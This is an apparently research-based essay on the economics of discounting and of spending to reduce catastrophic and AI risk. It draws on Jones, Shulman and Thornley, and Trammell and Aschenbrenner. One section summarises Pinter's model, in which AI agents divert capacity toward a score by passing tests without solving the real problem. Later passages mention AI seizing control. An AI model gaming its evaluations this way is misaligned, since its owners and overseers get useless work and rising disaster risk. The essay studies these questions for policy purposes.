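A fund is a real alternative to a sea wall only if someone sets it up and later governments leave it alone. If each year carries a 5 percent chance that a government spends the fund on something else, the expected payout on a dollar invested at 15 percent drops from $20 to about $7.40. If the legislature rejects the sea wall and cuts taxes instead, and households spend most of the tax cut, the next generation gets neither the wall nor the fund.

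Some economists reply that the money need not change hands. A standard cost-benefit analysis approves a policy when the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kelleher rejects this defence of market discount rates on two grounds. First, the economist Robin Boadway proved in 1974 that a policy can pass the test even when no scheme of compensation would leave everyone at least as well off. Second, a poor person who loses to a rich one gains nothing from the fact that the rich one could have paid. The same objection applies to a government that turns down a project for descendants because it could set up a fund for them instead, but never creates the fund.

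Kelleher examines three other reasons for tying discount rates to market interest rates. One is that market rates show how much a society values its future. He replies that even though they may show this, they can't settle how much people ought to value it. Another is the opportunity cost argument. He objects that interest rates measure private returns, and an investment that pays its owner well can harm other people. For example, a fund of shares in polluting companies might make descendants richer but leave them worse off because of the pollution.

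The reason Kelleher takes most seriously is one he finds in Nordhaus's work. It starts from a bargain that future people cannot actually make, in which the present generation has the right to pollute and they pay it to cut its emissions. The present generation would take out a loan, spend it on its own consumption and leave the debt to its descendants, who would gladly repay it in exchange for a better climate. Because the payment comes through a loan, market interest is the right way to convert it into today's dollars. Kelleher thinks philosophers have misread this as a claim about how much future welfare matters. But he adds that the relevant interest rates are those that would exist if the bargain took place, not those we observe. And Nordhaus recommends the emission cuts without the payments, which is why the present generation loses on net in his figures.

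If future people repay the cost, spending on AI safety need not take from the poorer present generation to benefit richer descendants. Suppose a government borrows a dollar at 15 percent for safety work and leaves the debt of $20 to people twenty years from now. If the added safety is worth more than $20 to them, they gain, and the present generation has given up nothing. But who should pay depends on who holds which rights. If future people are entitled to a world without a certain danger, whoever creates that danger owes them the payment.

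Compensation also requires that the victims be alive to receive it. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent an accident that would otherwise kill a thousand people twenty years from now. Invested at 15 percent, compounded continuously, the same money would grow to about $20 billion, or $20 million per victim, but none of the victims could collect it. Investing might still be the better choice if a government then used the $20 billion to save more than a thousand other people. It would have to keep the money for this purpose and find lives that money can save. If the accident kills everyone, nobody is left to benefit from the fund.

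### When private returns overstate what society gains

The 15 percent in the example is the investor's return. The return to society may be lower, because AI systems can harm people who do not own them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models one way this could happen. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents that pursue partly the firm's profit and partly a score the owner does not value, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Capacity used for the score produces nothing useful. As agents across the economy divert more capacity to it, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

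Each owner decides how much capacity to install while taking wages and the risk of disaster as given, but both change when all firms expand together. Firms bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more capacity. The extra diversion raises the risk of disaster, which lowers the expected profit from useful work. Because agents weigh that profit against their score, they then divert even more. In the one-industry version of the model, all of these effects lower the social return, provided that agents already divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not so strong that it becomes self-sustaining.

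In Pinter's numerical example, adding one more unit of capacity at the level the market chooses requires giving up 0.200 units of well-being. Investors gain the same amount, but society gains only 0.141. Welfare would be highest with 14 percent less capacity. If the same proportion applied to the fund, $20 for the investor would be about $14 for society. The parameter values are illustrative, and when Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible ones, their central answers implied fairly little diversion and little added risk for now.

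The result can also reverse. With two industries, say software and consumer devices, more AI in device-making can make software scarcer and raise its price. Useful work then pays better for the agents that write software, and total diversion may fall. If it does, the market invests too little in one of the industries, so it would be wrong to mark down every private return on AI by the same amount.

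Pinter also considers spending on verification, which makes agents less inclined to divert capacity. Adding verification while leaving AI investment unchanged does not always raise welfare, because it drives up wages, which partly restores the incentive to divert. But a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can reduce the risk without reducing useful production. In that case, safety spending is worth more than the high-return investment it displaces, although no single firm would see the benefit in its own accounts.

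Market interest rates can also mislead before advanced AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that AI will one day replace all human labour and that the income from this labour will go to households in proportion to their wealth on that day. Each household then has a reason to save even if saving doesn't increase production, because it wants a larger share than its neighbours. Lending money puts a household at a disadvantage in this competition, so lenders require a high interest rate.

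Maresca simulates the model with two sets of forecasts of when such AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. One-year interest rates start at 9.85 percent with Cotra's dates and 16.34 percent with Metaculus's, but both would be about 3 percent without the race for wealth. The race also raises thirty-year rates to a little over 12 percent, from 7.2 percent with Cotra's dates and 5.7 percent with Metaculus's. But the return that capital earns in production falls as households accumulate more of it. Since all households save alike, nobody's share of wealth increases, and all of them would be better off if they could agree to save less.

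A government that discounted at 16 percent in such an economy would mistake a contest over shares for productive investment. One household can turn a dollar into more by lending to another, but society cannot, because the borrower pays whatever the lender receives. The model's numbers are less reliable than its logic. Households initially save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca calls extreme, and they all hold the same beliefs and start with the same wealth. The model describes what interest rates would do if everyone took the forecasts seriously, and what we can infer about AI from current bond prices is a separate question.

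### The American rates of 3 and 7 percent

The United States has used both traditions side by side for years. Cordes (2026) recounts that the federal default discount rate was once 10 percent, then 7, and that from 2003 there were two default rates, 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption, and the higher one reflects the pre-tax return on private capital. With yearly compounding, a benefit of $1 million in twenty years is worth about $554,000 today at 3 percent and $258,000 at 7 percent. A regulation that costs $400,000 now and produces that benefit would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 3 percent but fail at 7 percent.

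In November 2023 OMB replaced the pair with a single rate of 2 percent, based on the average inflation-adjusted return on government bonds over the previous thirty years. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that OMB dropped the 7 percent rate and let the new rate decline to 1.1 percent for the most distant effects. OMB now directed agencies to account for lost investment through the shadow price of capital. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) gives the starting dates as March 2024 for proposed rules and January 2025 for most final ones.

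The new method was in effect only briefly. In early 2025 the White House (2025) issued an executive order directing OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. That April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same for the companion rules on federal spending, restoring a 1992 text with a standard rate of 7 percent. In March 2026 OMB (2026) issued updated rates, but only for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and said that they do not apply to regulations or public investment.

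Regulators therefore still have to report results at both 3 and 7 percent. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses only 7 percent when it adds up savings from deregulation, according to its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*. It treats a rule that costs $200 million a year as permanent, which gives a present cost of $2.9 billion, and it counts a one-time saving of $200 million as $14 million a year.

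None of these rates would keep up with an AI boom. If bond returns jumped from 2 to 20 percent and stayed there, the thirty-year average used in the 2023 method would have reached only 3.8 percent after three years. The fixed 7 percent rate would not change until someone rewrote the rules. If private investment earned society 15 percent, an agency using the 7 percent rate could approve a project that returns about $4 per dollar after twenty years, when the same dollar invested privately could have grown to $20.

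## The case that growth itself buys safety

High returns are one reason to grow the economy rather than pay for particular projects to help descendants. Another is that rich societies tend to accept less danger than poor ones. If that holds for extinction risk, a generation that wants its descendants to survive may do better by making them rich sooner than by giving up income for safety now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this idea into an economic model and posted a draft in a forum thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). He summed up its message in *The Risks of Stagnation* as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The economist Philip Trammell, who supervised the original work, later rebuilt the model with him. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that even people who care only about humanity's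 survival should usually welcome faster technological progress.

### Why richer people buy more safety

In Aschenbrenner's original model, workers and scientists produce either consumption goods or safety goods. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe, which economists call the hazard rate, is

h = h̄ × C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption, H is the quantity of safety goods and h̄ is a constant. Doubling consumption multiplies the risk by 2^ε, and doubling safety goods divides it by 2^β. If ε is smaller than β, an economy that expands both in step becomes safer without trying. If ε is larger, growth makes the world more dangerous unless people move from consumption work into safety work.

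They have a reason to move, because extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer, while staying alive matters as much as ever. Risk therefore rises and then falls. This inverted U is known as the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar path for inequality. Aschenbrenner suggests that we live in a "time of perils" near the start of the curve, when we can destroy ourselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. But if ε is far above β, no shift of workers is fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

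The 2024 version is simpler. Technology, A, grows at a steady rate g and sets the most that people could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection, such as pandemic monitoring, or by forgoing profitable but dangerous technologies. Then

C = A × x and h = h̄ × A^α × x^β

so α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β how strongly restraint reduces it.

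A planner chooses x each year to maximise expected well-being, discounted at a rate δ. Consuming 1 percent more adds well-being in proportion to C^(1−η), which shrinks as people get richer if η is above one. But it also raises the yearly risk of losing civilisation's entire future by about β percent. While people are poor, the extra consumption is worth the danger, so the planner sets x at one and lets the risk grow. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption for safety.

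Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with 2 percent growth, δ = 2 percent, η = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, starting in 1949, when war between nuclear superpowers became possible. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 percent chance, from today, of never destroying itself. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

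The shape of the formula is why this planner spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks, so the result gives only limited support to growing first and paying for safety later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the first dollars of safety spending are effective enough, the planner starts spending early, while the risk is still rising.

### What survival requires

The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk, or the sum of the yearly risks over all future time. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the sum reaches 1 after a thousand years, which leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving that long. The sum then keeps growing without limit, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. To have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk must fall towards zero quickly enough for the sum to stay finite.

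For this to happen, society must be able to reduce risk without becoming poorer. If it keeps consumption constant and spends all new output on safety, risk is proportional to A^(α−β), which falls only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, only driving consumption towards zero would prevent catastrophe, and the speed of growth doesn't affect whether it eventually happens.

The elasticity η must also be above one. After safety spending begins, the planner keeps the benefit of slightly more consumption equal to the harm from the added risk:

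C^(1−η) = β × h × v

where v is the value of civilisation's future. With η above one, well-being has a ceiling, so v levels off and h must fall in proportion to C^(1−η). If η is 2, the yearly risk halves each time consumption doubles. If η is below one, v grows as fast as the benefit of extra consumption, and the risk settles at a constant level above zero. At exactly one, the risk does fall, but too slowly for the sum to stay finite.

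The case against sacrificing for richer descendants has the same threshold when benefits are proportional to income. Anyone who relies on that argument therefore accepts the assumption about well-being that makes rich societies buy safety in this model.

When both conditions hold, the yearly risk eventually falls at the rate

g × (β − α)(η − 1) / (β + η − 1)

In the simulation, the risk falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes 173 years to halve. With 10 percent growth, it would fall by 2 percent a year and halve in 35 years.

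People give up much of their potential consumption for this safety. In the long run, consumption in the simulation grows at only 0.8 percent a year while technology grows at 2 percent, so after a century people consume about 30 percent of what they could. In the model, the sacrifice shifts to people who can bear it more easily, but it becomes enormous. Slower consumption growth also lowers the discount rate. With technology growing at 10 percent, consumption would grow at 4 percent, and the Ramsey rule would give δ + 6 percent instead of δ + 15 percent.

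### How faster growth lowers cumulative risk

Suppose that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. A level that carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year adds 2 percent to cumulative risk if society takes twenty years to pass through it, but only 1 percent if society takes ten. Over all levels of technology, the sum is

X = ∫ h(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Faster progress reduces the time spent at every level. The yearly risk may rise for a while, because society reaches the dangerous levels earlier, but society also leaves them earlier. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, bigger annual risks can be worth accepting if there are fewer years of risk overall.

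Stopping growth is the worst choice in this setting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

Faster growth also makes people willing to pay for safety sooner. Progress that takes 25 years at 2 percent growth takes five at 10 percent. A passage from Aschenbrenner's essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), describes the result as a smaller area under the risk curve.

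Even the expectation of growth can encourage safety spending, because a better future is worth more effort to protect. This works against the idea that a coming boom is a reason to sacrifice less, but the effect is modest. With the simulation's values, and leaving out extinction risk and the cost of safety, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent makes the future worth only about a sixth more, because well-being has a ceiling.

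How much survival improves depends on whether the acceleration lasts. In the simulation, a single jump that puts technology ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A permanent move to 10 percent growth would cut cumulative risk to a fifth or less, raising the chance of survival from 65 percent to at least 92 percent. A boom that collapses before safety spending begins lowers the chance of survival, because people face greater danger during the boom and then still have to live through all the dangerous years they had seemed to skip.

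Greater wealth also reduces risk less than greater concern for the future does. After safety spending begins, doubling the level of technology lowers the simulated yearly risk by about 13 percent, while doubling the value the planner places on the future lowers it by about 43 percent.

### When the danger comes from new discoveries

The danger discussed so far is state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology, as with nuclear arsenals that could be used in any year. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as switching on an AI system whose effects nobody knows. *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The distinction matters greatly for an AI boom, which would pack many new technologies into a few years.

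In the 2019 forum thread, Trammell accepted that the original model left out "experiments that might go wrong". But he guessed that most of today's danger comes from things that already exist. He thought that if the current risk were 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8 percent.

The 2024 paper adds transition risk by multiplying the yearly risk by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last one, as the economist Charles Jones assumes in his models of risky technology, including one about AI. In that case, faster progress brings the danger forward without changing the total. If ζ is above 1, discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together, so without a policy response, acceleration raises cumulative risk.

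Real economies face risk from both existing dangers and new discoveries. The table applies Trammell's guess to the amount of progress that takes a century at 2 percent growth, assuming safety policy doesn't change. At today's pace, existing dangers contribute 0.8 percentage points of risk and new discoveries contribute 0.2.

| Growth rate | Years needed | Risk from existing dangers | Total risk if ζ = 1 | Total risk if ζ = 2 |
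|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0.80% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.40% | 0.60% | 0.80% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.16% | 0.36% | 1.16% |
| 30% | 6.7 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 3.05% |

If ζ is 1, explosive growth is the safest path in the table. If ζ is 2, the safest growth rate is 4 percent, and 30 percent growth triples today's risk. Trammell guesses that discoveries cause one-fifth of the danger. If they cause four-fifths instead, and ζ is still 2, the safest rate falls to 1 percent.

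The December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) builds on this trade-off and finds that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the safest rate can be finite, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. If all the danger came from new discoveries, stopping growth completely would be safest. The results therefore support growth in general much more firmly than they support growth of 10 or 30 percent.

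A good policy response makes acceleration safer. The 2024 paper finds that once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1). With β = 2 and η = 1.5, that limit is 5 rather than 1. The limit is higher because faster development makes each year more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety.

This finding depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works equally well whether one laboratory or ten are running risky experiments, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates the advantage of shared measures. In their simulation, safety spending has not yet begun, so the stricter limit of 1 would apply to an acceleration today.

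### Rivalry and the missing planner

The planner in these models acts for the whole world. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher whose criticism a commenter reproduced in the 2019 thread, argues that this assumes away almost all of the problem. Such a planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons in war, so there would be no arsenals, and it would have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19. In reality, even the largest country receives only a small part of the benefit of making the world safer, and politicians care more about their time in office than about what happens later.

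Suppose the world in the simulation consisted of 25 equal countries, each counting only the benefits to its own citizens. At 2 percent growth, they would start spending on safety more than a century later than the planner, after the yearly risk had passed 1.5 percent. The chance of survival would drop from 65 percent to about 1 percent at most. Growth would still make these countries safer eventually, but few such worlds would last that long.

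Shulman's point about conflict is that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and they may do so however rich they are. More wealth could pay for larger arsenals. Competition between AI developers may have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on.

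Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. In their example, safety improves with time rather than with wealth, so the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows with the 1.5th power, the chance is zero. AI would resemble this case if learning to control it took years of work that money could not speed up.

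They reply that slowing down helps only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. The result holds even for a planner who cares little about the distant future. Even without a planner, spending less time at each dangerous level of technology reduces state risk, provided that technology eventually becomes safe and safety measures do not lag behind it. These replies answer the objection that the model needs unusually patient governments, but they don't show that rival governments will come close to what a single planner would do. The paper calls for more research on how policy goes wrong.

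Other critics doubt that wealth would control the most serious dangers. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's first model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, and its authors believe this answers his criticism. It still assumes that giving up consumption can keep reducing the danger at a steady rate. Real progress may be less regular, because a single invention can make protection much easier or much harder, and the order in which inventions arrive may matter more than their average pace.

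*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes these as models of an economy in which humans are still in charge. If AI systems took control before the risk peaked, people's greater willingness to pay for safety would come too late. A commenter in the 2019 thread similarly argued that if dangerous AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never materialise.

In another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggests that the argument may fail if the risk curve peaks very high, as it could with AI. In the model, however, a higher peak is a stronger reason to pass it quickly, provided the peak is equally high at any speed. The commenter also asks whether society could flatten the peak by spending a larger share of its resources on safety without slowing growth. The model allows this, since the planner can lower x while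 technology keeps advancing.

Some readers have nevertheless used the paper to argue against caution in general. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, concludes from it that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also support well-targeted measures to reduce risk today if these do little to slow progress across the economy. A test that catches a dangerous AI system and causes only a short delay could meet that standard, while a broad halt to research would have to prevent enough transition risk to offset the extra years of state risk.

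## The case that prevention protects people alive today

Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge policies by humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely. But people who don't think about the distant future still want to live through the next twenty years, and many experts think AI could cause a catastrophe by then. If those experts are right, most of the people who pay for AI safety are also people it protects, so the spending is more like an insurance premium than a gift to rich descendants.

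The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because an insurer pays out after a loss and an extinction would leave nobody to pay. Safety spending is more like a smoke alarm, which costs money whether or not a fire starts and makes a fatal fire less likely.

### The richer people are partly ourselves

In a country where yearly births equal 1 percent of the population, about 95 percent of the people who will be alive in five years are already alive, as are about 80 percent of those who will be alive in twenty. At 10 percent annual growth, a 40-year-old whose consumption keeps pace with the average will consume 7.4 times as much at 60. Over twenty years, therefore, most of the richer beneficiaries in the case against sacrifice are the same people who made the sacrifice.

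A person who pays for prevention at 40 and benefits at 60 has not lost anything to a richer stranger, which answers much of the complaint about fairness. But if she is richer by then, extra income does her no more good than it would do someone else's equally rich grandchild, so the Ramsey rule discounts it just as heavily.

But she can enjoy none of that later wealth if she dies at 50. How much prevention protects people like her depends on when the catastrophe would occur. Shulman and Thornley, whose cost-benefit study appears below, calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. For a catastrophe a century away, the share would be close to zero.

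### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the response to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit the deaths. If AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, a comparable effort might be worthwhile.

US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum is so large because death would take all the years a person has left, perhaps forty. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year.

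Jones then builds a model. A typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, with a probability p(x) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

where V is the well-being of the life that remains after the danger has passed and β is a small discount for the wait. Descendants have no weight in this expression. At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption:

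u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being that the person gives up, and the right side is the fall in risk multiplied by what survival is worth. Multiply both sides by x, divide by u′(c) × c and write s for the share of income that goes to safety. The condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is βV/(u′(c)c), the worth of the remaining years measured in years of current consumption.

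Jones first makes the cautious assumptions that the risk is 1 percent and that raising spending by 1 percent lowers it by 0.01 percent of its level. Consumption per person is about $56,000, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which suggests spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

This formula compares a person's consumption today with the same person's survival, so it does not discount the benefit on the grounds that people will be richer. Growth enters only through V. It raises optimal spending by making the future better, but the size of the increase depends on how the value of life changes with income.

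For a fuller estimate, Jones specifies how spending reduces the danger:

p(x) = p₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

The risk is p₀ with no spending, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The constant α measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, η is 2, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

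Less favourable assumptions reduce optimal spending but don't bring it near zero. It is 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. More effective safety research can also lower optimal spending. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, the optimum drops to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

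Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in 33 percent of the runs it is zero, because the risk is so small, or spending reduces it so little, that even the first dollar does more good as consumption.

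Giving a little weight to future people raises optimal spending in the baseline to 29.5 percent. Jones counts one future generation, the same size as the present one, and values each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. The average across simulations rises to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs where the optimum is no spending drops to 15 percent.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

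Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the 15.8 percent figure. In Jones's baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP eliminates half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each person $85,000.

The discrepancy arises because the equation in the March 2025 version of the paper counts ten years of safety spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes each dollar of safety spending ten times as expensive relative to its benefit. The table shows the solutions to Jones's equation with one year of cost and with ten, keeping every value not shown at its baseline.

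| Initial risk | Concern for future people | Optimal share of GDP, one year's cost | Optimal share of GDP, all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1% | One generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | None | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | None | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, purely self-interested people should start spending only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. In most of the simulated runs, the best amount to spend would be zero, because Jones draws the risk from values below 2 percent. The cautious first estimate also falls, from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to 0.18 percent.

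Even after the correction, self-interest justifies spending on prevention if the risk is as high as many AI researchers believe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. At those risk levels, the corrected optimal spending is 8 to 16 percent of GDP. If the risk is only 1 percent, people need another reason to pay, such as concern for their descendants or evidence that safety spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

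### A programme with a price

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do assume that money achieves more, at least for the first few hundred billion dollars. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next hundred years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least five-ninths, so each American faces a risk of about 1 percent over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

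They propose a programme that includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, better protective equipment, a national network for detecting new diseases in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They budget $400 billion over ten years, although the items they price add up to about $320 billion. Almost $300 billion of that would go to pandemic defence, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

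Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average among 330 million people.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
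- If all the benefit arrives after ten years, a 7 percent discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. The benefit is still about $517 billion if only Americans alive in 2025 are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that figure, a central estimate of the value of a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

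A discount rate of 20 percent, which the Ramsey rule gives for 10 percent growth, would shrink the $1.27 trillion to about $172 billion, and the programme would fail. But that calculation holds the value of life fixed while the economy grows, although people generally pay more for safety as they get richer.

This study differs from Jones's mainly in how much it assumes each dollar lowers the risk. At Jones's baseline rate, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of at least 0.1 points, twenty times as large. They argue that across a thousand worlds like ours, the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That may well be true, since the first measures against a neglected danger are often the cheapest, but it is a judgement, and it concerns a programme that is mostly pandemic defence.

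The AI portion can be much less effective and still be worth its cost. By the same conservative calculation, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by one in 65,000.

Even a programme that is a bargain for everyone together may go unfunded if people have to pay for it individually. Shulman and Thornley point out that nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but almost nobody would gain enough personally to justify working for one. An American who gives $1,200, an equal share of the $400 billion, pays the full amount but gets only a tiny part of the protection it buys. People can buy this kind of insurance only together, usually through taxes.

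### Does concern for the future ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley appeal to present lives partly because they think a better-known argument would justify too much. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. As a guide to policy, that premise could justify almost any burden on people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to avoid slightly dangerous technologies, and voters would not tolerate such policies for long.

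They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety, because it already supports the most effective measures and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that a spreading disease destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would cut the total by half a percentage point. But if an early warning system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would cut the total by only a quarter of a point.

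Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund these according to how much citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If the average American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

Ord disagrees that longtermism asks too much. Believing that people matter equally whenever they live doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, any more than believing that they matter equally wherever they live does. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force some people to give up for others. People can also think extinction is especially bad for reasons other than the number of future lives lost. For example, they may feel that their generation has a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. Ord's proposals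 are also modest. Ord proposes raising spending on existential risk from under a thousandth of a percent of world output to at least a hundred times that, and perhaps to 1 percent in the long run.

The reply was that his objection applies to the argument from the number of future lives, and that other longtermist arguments may well avoid it. But those arguments don't tell a government how much risk reduction it should demand for each billion dollars. This seems right for budgets. Even when limits on sacrifice keep the policy reasonable, a finance ministry still needs a rule for when to stop spending, and the value of a statistical life supplies one.

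In practice, the two sides want to spend similar amounts. The $400 billion programme would cost about 0.14 percent of US GDP a year, and Ord's hundredfold increase would be roughly 0.1 percent of world output.

### How reliable are the risks and the returns?

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), presented at a conference that year, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praises Jones's paper for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but questions most of its inputs. The risk estimates come largely from surveys, and people judge small probabilities badly. Their answers depend on how vivid a danger seems and on the question's wording. Shulman and Thornley likewise note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different forecasts when questions were slightly reworded. Lashkari also quotes Thomas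 Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the survey's questions take the perspective of people who already fear extinction.

The bias could run in either direction, and it is important to find out which because optimal spending depends heavily on the level of risk. In the corrected version of Jones's model, with his assumed returns, optimal spending rises from nothing at a 1 percent risk to 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk.

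The argument also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. One of the surveys that Shulman and Thornley use included a question about human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". People who survived but lost control of their future would have suffered terribly, but the value of a statistical life does not measure that loss. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that researchers such as Jones assume a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them.

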